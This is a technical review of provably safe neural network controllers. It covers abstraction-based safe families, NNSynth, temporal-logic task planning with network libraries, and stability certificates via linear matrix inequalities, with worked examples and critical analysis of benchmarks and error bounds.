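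Each safe cell took about 0.9 seconds for data collection and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for training. At that rate, doubling the cells in the first workspace would add almost 14 minutes of data collection and training, compared with about 5 minutes for the larger finite model. Sun and Shoukry allow cells with the same controller box to share a network, which would make training time depend less on the number of cells. They also note that computing the successor sets, making the comparisons and training the local networks can all run in parallel.

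### More state variables

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. To test this effect, Sun and Shoukry used a two-input linear system that they describe as a chain of integrators, and kept the number of controller boxes fixed.

| State variables | Cells | Successor sets | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
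| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521.0 s |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258.1 s | 9,840.4 s |

They conclude that the method can handle a high-dimensional system in a reasonable time. The ten-dimensional case finished in under three hours, but its grid is extremely coarse. Each added variable only doubles the number of cells, which amounts to splitting that variable's range in two. A grid with ten intervals per variable would have ten billion cells. At the measured rate of about 15 milliseconds per cell, computing the successor sets alone would take one core more than four years.

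The test system is also easier to control than its dimension suggests. Its next state is x + Bu, where B is a fixed matrix and u has two entries. Every step therefore moves the state within the same plane, and its components in the other eight directions never change. The published results include running times but no count of safe cells, so they provide no evidence about coverage in ten dimensions.

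Fixing the number of boxes also hides how quickly that number can grow with the number of controller parameters. An affine law for ten state variables and two inputs has 22 parameters, compared with four for the wheeled robot. Halving the range of each of the 22 parameters once would produce about 4.2 million boxes.

A cleverer division of the state space can reduce the number of cells, but there is a limit. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* derives one by treating an abstraction as a form of data compression. The abstraction replaces the starting state with the label of its cell and then returns every trajectory that the finite model allows from there. The error D is the squared distance between the true trajectory and the most distant of these, averaged over time and over the starting states. For n state variables and a fixed trajectory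 length, the number of cells has to be at least a constant times

D^(−n/2).

Halving the typical distance divides D by four, which multiplies this minimum by 2ⁿ. Halving every side of every cell in a grid has the same effect, so no other partition can avoid the exponential growth.

The theorem is about systems without a free input, but it still applies to Sun and Shoukry's graph where its other assumptions hold, because that graph is an abstraction of the closed loop under each admissible controller. However, the constant depends on the dynamics and is smaller for simple systems. The bound also concerns average accuracy over the whole state space, while a safety proof needs high accuracy only where a small error could lead to an obstacle. An abstraction could therefore use fewer cells, and fewer inputs, by concentrating on the parts of the model that matter to the proof.

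### Searching near a trained network

One way to save work is to cover only some of the admissible controllers. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) first trains a network, then builds a finite model whose only control inputs are those close to the network's outputs.

The model here is partly unknown, unlike in the setting described so far. Gaussian process regression is used to learn the unknown part from data, and it predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. Transitions in the finite model therefore have probabilities, and the aim is to satisfy the specification within H steps with a probability of at least p. This probability is averaged over the cells, so a controller can meet the target and still have a low probability of success from some of them.

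The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a network by imitation or reinforcement learning.
2. Evaluate it at the center of each cell, which gives one proposed input per cell.
3. Add nearby inputs on a fine grid around each proposal, and compute the transition probabilities for these inputs only.
4. Find the best of the available inputs for each cell and time step.
5. If the average probability of success is high enough, stop. Otherwise, train a network to reproduce the controller just found, and continue training from there.

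Step 4 uses dynamic programming, which works backward from the time limit. Let V_t(q) be the highest probability of success from cell q at time t. Then

V_t(q) = max over u of Σ T(q' | q, u) · V_{t+1}(q'),

where the sum runs over all cells q' and T(q' | q, u) is the probability of moving from q to q' under input u. An ordinary abstraction-based method takes the maximum over every input on the grid. Here it covers only the inputs near the network's proposal, so most values of T are never needed.

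Because T comes from the center of each cell, the result is not exact for the other states. Sun and Shoukry correct for this with a margin. To guarantee p for the real system, the finite model has to achieve p + ς, with

ς = λ · H · 𝒜 · L.

Here λ is the cell width, 𝒜 is the volume of the state space, and L bounds how quickly the probability density of the next state changes with the current state.

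This margin is far too large to be useful in the first benchmark, a two-dimensional robot. The cells are 0.5 wide, the horizon is 16 steps and the area is 400, so the margin is 3,200 times L. The noise implies that L is about 0.15, which gives a margin of more than 400, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take more than three trillion cells. The success rate reported for this benchmark is therefore a result about the finite model, and the theorem does not transfer it to the continuous system.

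Sun and Shoukry compared the running time with that of AMYTISS, a tool for controlling systems with random disturbances (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020). The other two benchmarks were to keep five connected rooms at a comfortable temperature and to limit the number of vehicles in five sections of a road network.

| Benchmark | Cells × inputs | Average probability with NNSynth | NNSynth | AMYTISS |
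|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 variables | 705,600 | 96% | 49.0 s | 108.4 s |
| Rooms, 5 variables | 3.4 million | 95% | 319.1 s | 34,640 s |
| Traffic, 5 variables | 125 million | 80% | 367.7 s | 23,100 s |

The speedups are about 2, 108 and 62. The smaller search explains only part of them. For the rooms, NNSynth searched 49 of the 441 inputs per cell, a ninth of the work, but finished in less than a hundredth of the time. In a separate test, it took 631 seconds with 100 inputs per cell. If the time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, all 441 would take about 2,800 seconds, still only a twelfth of AMYTISS's time. Much of the speedup must therefore come from differences between the programs.

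The choice of hardware probably contributed. Sun and Shoukry ran the comparison on a single core, whereas Lavaei and colleagues designed AMYTISS to run in parallel on many processors, including graphics cards and cloud machines. The comparison shows that guidance from a network saves a lot of computation, but not how the two tools would compare on hardware that suits both.

On the robot benchmark, AMYTISS reached an average probability of 93%, slightly less than NNSynth. The two tools did not search exactly the same inputs, because NNSynth searches around the network's proposals, and those inputs need not lie on the fixed grid that AMYTISS uses. Narrowing the search cannot by itself produce a better controller, since a full search over the same inputs would include everything in the narrower one.

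The restricted search can miss good controllers. The robot's average probability was 55% with 4 inputs per cell, 81% with 16, 90% with 49 and 96% with 100. The network's own proposals were evidently far from optimal, and a designer who had stopped at 4 inputs might have concluded that the task was much harder than it is. For the rooms, increasing the inputs from 16 to 49 or 100 only raised the probability from 94% to 95%.

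Resuming training after a failed search also helps. In another test with the robot, a network trained for 250 passes through the data led to a controller with a probability of 54%. When Sun and Shoukry split the same amount of training into five rounds and ran a search after each, the probability rose from 30% after the first round to 90% after the fifth. The search can apparently move the network out of a poor solution when gradient descent alone would not.

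The final controller is a lookup table with one input for each cell and time step. The network is needed only to find the table, not at run time. This avoids the weight projection and the list of linear regions, but a designer who later wants different behavior has to search again instead of retraining within a safe family.

### Putting small cells where they are needed

Using small cells only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states can also make a finite model smaller. With the law u = 0.5x − 0.7 from the earlier example, that boundary is at 1.4. Halving four times, each time only the cell that contains the boundary, gives six cells with the same 78% coverage as the 32 equal cells.

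This kind of refinement fits Sun and Shoukry's method well. The safety proof does not require cells of equal size, and they note that adaptive partitioning would work in their framework, although they tested only grids chosen in advance. After splitting a rejected cell, a program needs to compute successor sets only for the new pieces. It keeps the other cells' successor sets and checks which new pieces those sets intersect. Then it repeats the backward search from the obstacles.

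*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) reviews methods that combine coarse and fine grids and need fewer cells than a uniform grid for safety and reachability tasks. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) presents an algorithm that refines the model as new measurements arrive and updates the previous solution instead of solving the whole problem again. This is particularly effective when the refinement is local. According to the paper, methods that divide the state space remain hard to scale to many dimensions.

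More recently, *$S^3$* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to place the grid lines. It starts with a fixed number of intervals per dimension and trains their widths. The loss estimates how far trajectories of the finite model can stray from real ones over a few steps. The model stays sound throughout because the program over-approximates the successor sets for whatever grid the training produces.

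They compared this with two older approaches. Counterexample-guided refinement looks for a path in the finite model that violates the specification, checks whether the real system could follow it, and splits cells along the path if not. The other approach gives all cells the same shape and optimizes their proportions. The table measures coverage directly, as the verified share of the states from which the given controller actually succeeds.

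| System | Cells | Counterexample-guided | Optimized cell shape | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 125,000 | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Wheeled robot | 1,000,000 | 45% | 81% | 79% |
| Car on a hill | 4,900 | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| Car on a hill | 10,000 | 44% | 28% | 30% |

For the wheeled robot, using eight times as many cells tripled the gradient method's coverage, while at 125,000 cells the method covered only three percentage points more than the optimized shape. So the number of cells mattered much more than the exact position of the grid lines. Local splitting did best for the car with 10,000 cells but worst for the robot with a million. It was also slow, taking 4,262 seconds for the robot compared with 1,098 for gradient descent. Peper and colleagues suggest combining the three methods, with local splitting as the last step.

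These percentages are not comparable with the 72% from 2021. Peper and colleagues verify that one fixed controller both avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal, and they count only states from which it succeeds. Sun and Shoukry's figure is the share of all cells that have at least one path to the goal in an optimistic graph. Gradient descent also needs a known controller, but Sun and Shoukry's method builds the finite model before the controller is known. A designer could optimize the grid for a typical control law, such as the one at the center of a promising box, and the proof would still cover all the others.

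### The scale that abstractions reach now

The 2026 experiments use far more cells than the 2021 experiments, but not many more state variables. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) built a 125,000-cell finite model of a wheeled robot and an 810,000-cell finite model of a robot with four state variables, on a personal computer with 18 GB of memory. Their program built the models without being given the dynamics, using samples and known limits on how quickly the next state changes with the current state and input.

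Treating each state variable separately saves the most memory. With 30 intervals for each of the four variables, a conventional model may have to store probabilities for up to 810,000 possible next cells for every combination of a current cell and an input. If the random disturbances of the variables are independent, the model needs only the probability of each interval for each variable, or 4 × 30 = 120 numbers per combination, and the probability of a cell is the product of four of them. In practice, both kinds of model leave out many of these entries. The model of the four-variable robot took up 3.4 GB, compared with 80 GB without the separation.

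The separation also reduced conservatism, raising the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. Each probability in the model is an interval that must hold for every state in the cell, and the program estimates these intervals from a limited number of samples. With fewer intervals to estimate, it can make each one tighter at the same overall confidence of 95%. Unlike the calculation at cell centers in NNSynth, this approach needs no extra margin for the other states in the cell.

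Nazeri and colleagues describe four dimensions as previously out of reach for abstractions built from data. Their method makes only the transitions easier to compute, so it still needs a grid whose number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. It also requires the disturbances to be independent. They leave adaptive grids to future work.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) reduces conservatism in another way. Its models assign a probability to a group of neighboring cells without specifying which of them the system enters. This can describe the system more accurately than separate bounds for each cell, and one version also removes the need to solve linear programs to find a controller.

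When the dynamics are known, parallel hardware makes it possible to handle somewhat larger systems. In 2020, Lavaei and colleagues used their tool AMYTISS to compute a parking controller for a car model with seven state variables. To save memory, the tool can recalculate transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them, but this takes longer.

For systems with many more variables, the usual advice is to simplify them first. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes a procedure that replaces a high-dimensional system with a model that has fewer variables, then divides only the smaller state space into cells. A safe family for the smaller model would protect the original system only if the successor sets also allowed for the difference between the model and the original system. That difference acts like an additional disturbance, so using too few variables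 can reduce coverage enough to offset the shorter computing time.

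## Tasks that are unknown during training

A safe family depends on where the obstacles are. If someone moves a wall, the designer has to search backward from the new obstacles, and a network trained for the old family may not belong to the new one. A delivery robot that worked in a different building every week would need new networks each time.

Sun, Fatnassi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe Model-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by training a set of networks in advance and combining some of them once the task is known. That conference paper covered only collision avoidance. In 2022, Sun and Shoukry extended the approach to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing when events happen, and they published a journal version in 2024.

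Training requires an approximate model f of the robot, the range of possible states and the bounded set of pairs (K, b). The workspace with its obstacles and goals, the task, the starting states and the error in f can all be unknown during training.

### Writing a task as a formula

A reach-avoid specification cannot express an order of events. Suppose that the state in the two-cell example is the position of a cart, which starts in cell B, has to pick up a parcel at the goal and must then deliver it to cell A. It may not enter A before the pickup, touch the obstacle or leave [0, 4]. Let a, g and o stand for the statements that the cart is in A, at the goal and in an unsafe place. In bounded linear temporal logic, the task is

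φ = (¬a U[0,H] g) ∧ (¬o U[0,H] a).

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The first half requires the cart to reach the goal within H steps and to stay out of A until then. The second half requires it to reach A within H steps and to stay out of unsafe places until then. Since the cart cannot be in two places at once, it must visit A after the goal.

Every formula of this logic combines basic statements using "not", "or" and a bounded "until". "Eventually g" is shorthand for "true until g", and "always safe" is shorthand for "not eventually unsafe".

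Co-safe linear temporal logic has no time bounds, but it can express only tasks that a finite run can complete. The formula (¬a U g) ∧ (¬o U a) is co-safe because nothing after the delivery can undo it. "Keep returning to the goal forever" is not co-safe because no finite run completes it.

### The automaton as memory

Standard software translates such a formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads where the system is at each step and records the task's progress. The automaton for the delivery task needs four states. Two of them, "done" and "failed", are final, and the table gives the next state for the other two.

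| Progress so far | Cart enters A | Cart enters B | Cart enters goal | Cart enters unsafe place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | failed | no parcel | parcel | failed |
| Parcel | done | parcel | parcel | failed |

The automaton in this example does not need to count steps, because the planning described below counts them. For a task with its own time window, such as being in B between steps 5 and 8, the automaton would need extra states to count steps.

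The automaton matters because a plain state-feedback controller computes the input from the current position alone. In cell B, the cart has to move right before the pickup and left after it. If the cart moves less than 1 at each step, it cannot jump over B, and no plain controller can complete the delivery from every starting state in B. Such a controller would have to bring the cart from anywhere in B to the goal before it enters A. But when the cart leaves the goal with the parcel, it enters B again, and the same controller brings it back to the goal, so it never reaches A. More neurons or better training would not help, because the controller would still compute the same input at a given position with or without the parcel.

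### The library and the decision process

Before the task is known, Sun and Shoukry train a library with one local network for each pair of a cell and a controller box. Weight projection ensures that each network belongs to its box throughout its cell. The library for the delivery example could use two boxes, both with k between −0.05 and 0.05. The right box has b between 0.55 and 0.65, and the left box has b between −0.65 and −0.55. The library would then have six networks, one for each box in each of the three cells (A, B and the goal).

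Once the task is known, a program builds a Markov decision process, a finite model in which each choice leads to possible next states with given probabilities. Its states are the cells and its choices are the controller boxes. As in NNSynth, Gaussian process regression estimates the model error, here as a mean μ(x, u) and a variance σ²(x, u), so the next state is normally distributed around f(x, u) + μ(x, u). The program evaluates this distribution once for each cell and box, at the center of the cell, using the control law at the center of the box. The probability of moving to another cell is the share of the distribution that falls inside it.

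For cell B and the right box, the centers are x = 2.5 and u = 0.6, so the mean next state is 3.1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the cart reaches the goal with probability 69% and stays in B with probability 31%. The left box moves the cart from the goal to B, and from B to A, with the same probabilities.

The next step is to combine this model with the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs (q, s) of a cell and an automaton state. When the cart enters a new cell, the table above determines the new automaton state. The probability of completing the task is then the probability of reaching "done", so maximizing it is an ordinary reachability problem.

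The dynamic programming that NNSynth uses also solves this problem, with pairs (q, s) instead of cells and controller boxes instead of inputs. The highest probability of success at step k, V_k(q, s), is 1 if s is "done". At step H it is 0 for every other s, and at earlier steps it is

V_k(q, s) = max over P of Σ T(q' | q, P) · V_{k+1}(q', s'),

where s' is the automaton state after the system enters q'. The box that attains the maximum determines which network to use. The choice depends on the cell, the progress of the task and the time step.

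In cell B, this selects the right network without the parcel and the left network with it. The delivery takes three moves between cells, each with a 69% chance of succeeding per step. The computed probability of success is therefore 33% for H = 3, 83% for H = 5 and 99% for H = 8.

The designer has to choose the cells before knowing where the obstacles will be. Sun and Shoukry's theory assigns each cell a fixed set of true statements, so it doesn't allow an obstacle to cover only part of a cell. One solution is to treat every cell that touches an obstacle as unsafe and to count a cell as part of the goal only if the whole cell lies inside the goal. This preserves the guarantee but may block a narrow passage.

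### The gap between computed and true probability

The decision process describes the centers of cells and boxes, but the robot is usually somewhere else, under a slightly different law. Sun and Shoukry prove that the true probability of success differs from the computed one by at most

H · Z · Δ,

where H is the number of steps, Z is the number of automaton states and Δ bounds the error per step. With m inputs and n state variables, Δ is the largest value over all cells of

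Λ·w + β·L·w + √(m(n+1)) · ρ · β · d.

Here w is the width of a cell and d is the width of a controller box. The constants Λ and β measure how strongly the distribution of the next state depends on the current state and on the input. L is the steepest slope of the local networks in the cell, and ρ is the largest distance of any state from zero. The first term accounts for the distance between the actual state and the center of the cell. The second accounts for the change in the network's output over that distance, and the third accounts for the difference between the network's law and the law at the center of the box.

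In the delivery example, a change in x or u shifts the next state by the same amount. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, this makes Λ and β at least 0.8/σ, or 4 for σ = 0.2. With w = 1, d = 0.1, L = 0.05 and ρ = 4, the three terms are 4, 0.2 and about 2.3, so Δ is about 6.5. For H = 5 and Z = 4, the bound is about 129, which is vacuous because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

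Reducing it to 0.1 would require cells and boxes about 1,300 times narrower. That is feasible in one dimension, where A, B and the goal would together have about 3,900 cells, but not in three. For a wheeled robot in a square room 5 meters wide, with 35 steps, three automaton states and the same value of Λ, the grid would need almost 12 billion cells just to bring the contribution of the first term below 1.

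The bound is loose partly because the proof sums the error over all possible next automaton states, which produces the factor Z. But the next cell determines the next automaton state, so only one term in the sum can be nonzero. Without the factor, the bound in the example falls from 129 to about 32, which is still vacuous.

The bound also gets worse as the robot becomes more predictable, because Λ and β grow as σ shrinks. With little noise, two nearby states in the same cell can move almost certainly to different next cells, and a model that evaluates only the center of each cell cannot distinguish them.

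Some margin is necessary, however. For H = 3, the decision process gives the cart a 33% chance of reaching the goal from anywhere in B. From x = 2, under the laws u = 0.6 and u = −0.6, the true chance is below 5%. The cart would have to either reach the goal in its first step, after which its expected position is only 2.6, or cross all of B in a single later step.

Sun and Shoukry also describe a loop that halves the cells and boxes until the computed probability reaches a required value p. Their guarantee is then p − HZΔ, but the loop does not check this value, so it can stop on a grid for which the guarantee is still vacuous. To get a meaningful guarantee, a designer would have to continue until V₀ − HZΔ is large enough.

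### A probability instead of a worst case

A coarse grid reduces the original method's coverage but leaves its proof valid. In the extended method, a coarse grid can make the computed probability too high, and the error term that should correct for this becomes useless.

The guarantee uses probabilities because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. Every cell therefore has some chance of leading to an obstacle, and a worst-case search would reject all of them. The guarantee also needs a time limit, because safety usually can't be guaranteed forever. With a 0.1% chance of a collision at each step, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 steps is 63%.

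The calculation also depends on the Gaussian process. Sun and Shoukry acknowledge that their analysis assumes the estimated model error is correct. If the Gaussian process underestimates the noise in part of the workspace, the calculation will be too optimistic there.

As in the original method, the guarantee depends only on each network belonging to its box and having a limited slope, not on how well it was trained. A controller that applied the law at the center of the selected box would match the decision process more closely than any other member of the box, and the third error term would disappear. Training a network is therefore worthwhile only if it improves something else, such as energy use or similarity to an expert.

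More recent methods avoid some of the error term by computing bounds directly. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025) uses a decision process with uncertain transition probabilities, which yields a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success. The paper tests these bounds on a temperature-control problem with 500 simulations from each starting state. One task, which has no time limit, is to bring the temperature into a narrow range while keeping it within safe limits.

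Such bounds always lie between 0 and 1, but on a coarse grid they can be just as uninformative. In the delivery example, the chance of moving from B to the goal under the right box ranges from 0.3% to almost 99%, depending on the state and the law, and a cautious planner has to use the lowest value.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, also compute provable lower bounds for temporal-logic tasks. They reduce the computation by using the fact that the agents move independently, and they test the method on linear systems. In some methods, however, the error still grows with time. The error bound in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) increases linearly with the number of steps, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty because the model comes from data.

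### Tests in new workspaces

A complete library would take a long time to train. In one of Sun and Shoukry's tests, with 4,096 cells, training took about 0.9 seconds per network. With the 900 boxes of their finest division, the full library would contain almost 3.7 million networks and take more than five weeks to train on one processor core.

They therefore train only the networks that a few training tasks require. If a new task needs a network that is not in the library, the program copies the weights of the closest one that is, trains them briefly and projects them onto the new box. The distance between two networks is a weighted sum of the distance between the centers of their cells and the distance between the centers of their boxes.

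For the simulated wheeled robot, the partial library came from a single workspace. Training and projecting its 658 networks took 2,368 seconds. In one new workspace, the robot reached the goal in 35 steps and needed 28 networks that were missing from the library. Training them took 10.5 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds each, compared with 3.6 seconds for each original network. Almost all of the difference is because the new networks were trained for 80 episodes instead of 800.

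The robot can have used at most 35 networks in 35 steps, so at least four fifths of them were new. The library mainly supplied initial weights, and few of its networks were ready to use. The 10.5 seconds cover only the cells on one route, and another starting state might need other networks. Still, 0.4 seconds is less than the robot's one-second time step, so the program could train a missing network when the robot enters its cell.

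The robot also succeeded in the other new workspaces, including one in the journal version with a very different arrangement of obstacles. These results consist of one plotted trajectory per workspace, or three for the last one, so they show that the method can work but do not establish a success rate.

Planning can take much longer than training the missing networks. In a separate test on a linear system, Sun and Shoukry measured how long it took to build the decision process and choose the networks.

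| Cells | Boxes | Building the decision process | Choosing networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1 s | 21.8 s |
| 1,000 | 900 | 13.3 s | 193.2 s |
| 4,096 | 100 | 145.6 s | 383.8 s |
| 4,096 | 900 | 164.6 s | 3,444.4 s |

For each cell, the program considered only the 25 boxes closest to the output of a trained network, so the time to build the process hardly depended on the total number of boxes. Choosing networks took nine times as long with nine times as many boxes, which suggests that this step still looped over all of them. Restricting it to the 25 relevant boxes could make it much faster.

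A small change to the workspace takes less time to handle. While the PiCar was driving laps around an obstacle, the experimenters removed part of the obstacle. Choosing the networks again took 0.47 seconds, and the car then followed a better route. Its networks had been trained only on a simple model of the car, and the experimenters used measurements from the real car only to estimate the model error.

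### The comparison with PEARL

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a controller on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Sun and Shoukry compared their method with PEARL, an established meta-reinforcement learning algorithm from 2019. PEARL trains a controller network together with a second network that summarizes experience from the current task in a few numbers (five in this comparison). The controller receives these numbers along with the robot's state. In a new task, PEARL collects some trajectories and uses them to update the five numbers, but leaves the controller's weights unchanged.

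The four training workspaces differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. In the three new workspaces, the robot had to pass the obstacles on a different side, so no successful path from training could be gradually bent into a successful new one without crossing an obstacle. Earlier research had found such changes difficult for meta-reinforcement learning.

In a familiar workspace, PEARL produced a safe trajectory after collecting two trajectories, but in the three new workspaces its trajectories were still unsafe after it had collected 100. Sun and Shoukry's controller reached the goal safely in all of them.

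But the two methods had very different information. Sun and Shoukry's program received the map, the formula and a model of the car, and could plan a new route and train missing networks. PEARL had to infer what had changed from its own trajectories. The result is good evidence that planning with a map handles a change of route better than adapting five numbers. It provides little evidence about how much the projected networks contributed, because a planner that used the central law of each box might also have succeeded.

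Sun and Shoukry concede that the additional planning for each task weakens their claim that the method generalizes to unseen tasks. This is a minor drawback for a robot that already has a map.

### Learned controllers for unseen formulas

Since 2025, several research groups have each trained a single controller that accepts new temporal-logic formulas without further training. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a set of benchmarks for this problem, describes the aim as optimizing a controller over a distribution of tasks, where the controller takes the formula as input. The solution to the memory problem is the same as before, except that the automaton state is now part of the network's input instead of selecting a network from a library.

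In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) use the automaton to split a formula into a sequence of reach-avoid tasks, which the controller completes in order. One of their test formulas requires the system to avoid *a* until it reaches *b*, then avoid *c* until it reaches *d*, then avoid *e* until it reaches *f*. Their method can also detect that a subtask is impossible and search for an alternative.

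They use Büchi automata, which can describe tasks that never end, such as patrolling several rooms forever. Sun and Shoukry's theory does not cover such tasks. In their patrolling tests, Sun and Shoukry increased the time limit until the program found a solution, so the result applies to a finite patrol.

Splitting a task can produce subtask solutions that do not fit together well, as *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes. For example, a robot may enter the first room through the nearest door even though another door would shorten the rest of the trip. Dynamic programming on the product avoids this, at least within the finite model, because it evaluates the entire task.

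Another option is to give the network more information about what remains to be done. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) labels each automaton state with a structured description of the remaining task and builds the automaton only as far as needed. Its controller solved complex tasks on which earlier methods failed. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) also derives the network's input from the automaton, using its transitions, so the network does not have to learn what "until" means from experience.

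These methods do not need a grid, and a new formula requires no planning over thousands of cells. But the evidence for their controllers is experimental. A high average success rate over many formulas gives no bound on the probability of success for a particular formula and starting state. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) write in *SpecRLBench* that how well such methods generalize to new formulas and environments is still not well understood.

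Sun and Shoukry's bound applies to each formula and starting state, and a finer grid makes it tighter. But the bound is probably vacuous on the grids they could feasibly use, in which case the evidence for their controllers is also experimental.

Safe meta-reinforcement learning offers other kinds of assurance. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train a function to estimate the probability that a robot will avoid unsafe states forever, given its state and its current belief about the task. A filter uses this estimate to reject dangerous inputs, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimate is.

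Two other methods have safety proofs. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that the controller satisfies its safety constraints at every step of its adaptation to a new task. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves safety during operation on the new task and tests its algorithm on navigation in small grid worlds. In this field, a safety constraint usually limits the expected total cost of unsafe behavior, which is weaker than the worst-case requirement that a safe family meets.

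## Other sets of weights that can be verified as a whole

A safe family requires a grid of cells, which accounts for much of the computation. Other methods also verify a whole set of weights and keep training inside it, but they use a single certificate for all or a large part of the state space. They usually need only one network, though most prove a simpler property than a reach-avoid specification.

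### Stability from bounds on the neurons

A stable system settles at a target state. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, train controllers for exponential stability. If x is the deviation from the target, this means that

‖x_t‖ ≤ C · ρ^t · ‖x_0‖

for every starting state x_0, with a constant C and a rate ρ below 1. The deviation may grow at first, by a factor of up to C, but it must eventually shrink to zero.

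A single neuron is enough to show how one proof can cover many weights. In the two-cell system x' = x + u, let the target be 3.5, the middle of the goal, and let e = x − 3.5. The controller is

u = −k·e − w·tanh(e).

The value of tanh(e) always lies between 0 and e, so it equals s·e for some s between 0 and 1. Control theorists call this a sector bound, and ReLU satisfies the same one. The closed loop becomes

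e' = (1 − k − w·s) · e.

With the Lyapunov function V = e², it is enough to show that V shrinks by a factor of at least ρ² at every step. This holds if 1 − k − w·s lies between −ρ and ρ for every s from 0 to 1. The expression is affine in s, so only the two ends matter:

−ρ ≤ 1 − k ≤ ρ and −ρ ≤ 1 − k − w ≤ ρ.

These inequalities describe a parallelogram of weights (k, w), and every controller in it is exponentially stable.

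The bound also excludes some good controllers. The law u = −tanh(e) has k = 0, so it violates the first condition for any ρ below 1. Yet it reduces the deviation by at least 39% at each step from anywhere in cells A and B. The law fails because the condition must hold for all states, and tanh(e) is tiny compared with e far from the target.

For systems with several state variables, Gu and colleagues use V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ, where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The vector ζ contains the system's state and the controller's memory. Their controllers are recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next and can therefore work with incomplete measurements, such as a pendulum's angle without its speed. After a change of variables, each neuron's input v_i and output z_i satisfy |z_i| ≤ |v_i|. The proof then requires

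V(ζ') − ρ²V(ζ) + Σ λ_i (v_i² − z_i²) ≤ 0

for all ζ and z, with positive numbers λ_i. The sum is never negative for a real neuron, so V(ζ') ≤ ρ²V(ζ).

The left-hand side is quadratic in ζ and z, so a certain matrix must have no positive eigenvalue. This matrix contains products of the weights with P and λ, which makes the set of allowed weights non-convex. A standard rearrangement removes the products but introduces inverse matrices. Gu and colleagues replace each inverse with a linear lower bound. In one dimension, they replace 1/q with 2p − p²q, its tangent at q = 1/p, where p is a guess at the solution.

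The result is a linear matrix inequality, which requires a symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. The entries of this matrix are affine in the unknowns. For a fixed guess, the weights that satisfy the inequality form a convex set, and all of them stabilize the system. The set leaves out other stabilizing weights, and how many it leaves out depends on the guess.

### Projected policy gradient

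Training alternates between two steps. A policy gradient step, which is a standard reinforcement learning update, moves the weights toward higher reward. A projection then solves

minimize ‖θ − θ'‖² + ‖Q₁ − P̄⁻¹‖² + ‖Q₂ − Λ̄⁻¹‖²
subject to the linear matrix inequality in θ, Q₁ and Q₂.

Here θ' contains the weights after the gradient step, in the transformed variables, and P̄ and Λ̄ are the current guesses for P and for the diagonal matrix of the λ_i. The inverses of the solutions Q₁ and Q₂ become the next guesses. The problem is a semidefinite program, which is convex and has standard solvers.

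Sun and Shoukry's linear program adjusts only the output layer and may have no solution. Here all the weights can change, and if the first projection has a solution, so do all later ones. The tangent touches the curve at the new guess, so the weights from one projection satisfy the next inequality.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, using 16 neurons and 16 memory variables in most of them and 20 of each for a power grid with 10 generators. The runs took tens of minutes on a 36-core machine. With this method, the plotted trajectories converged in every task. Ordinary policy gradient produced diverging trajectories from some starting states in every task except car steering, which is stable without control. These results come from three runs per task.

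The proof covers every starting state if the system is linear, and five of the six tasks used linear models. For the nonlinear pendulum, the proof relies on a sector bound stated only for angles up to 1.4 radians, so it applies only to trajectories that stay within that range. Gu and colleagues set ρ = 1 for both pendulum tasks, so the certificate shows that the deviation stays bounded but not that it shrinks. In the other four tasks, ρ was 0.98, which guarantees that the deviation after 200 steps is at most 0.018·C times the initial one.

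### Disturbances and larger networks

*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends this approach to systems with disturbances. The method can, for example, limit the total squared deviation that a disturbance causes to γ² times the disturbance's total square. After each training step, the program checks whether a certificate exists for the new weights and projects them only if the check fails.

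In the pendulum experiment, the reward penalized only torque. Two unconstrained networks learned to apply no torque and let the pendulum fall. The constrained network kept it upright and incurred about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The balancing was therefore due to the constraint, and the reward only reduced the torque used.

In another experiment, the controlled system was a cart carrying a flexible rod, but the certificate was based on a simpler model with a rigid rod and a bounded error. The bound was large enough to include the flexible rod, so the guarantee (γ = 0.99) also applied to the flexible system.

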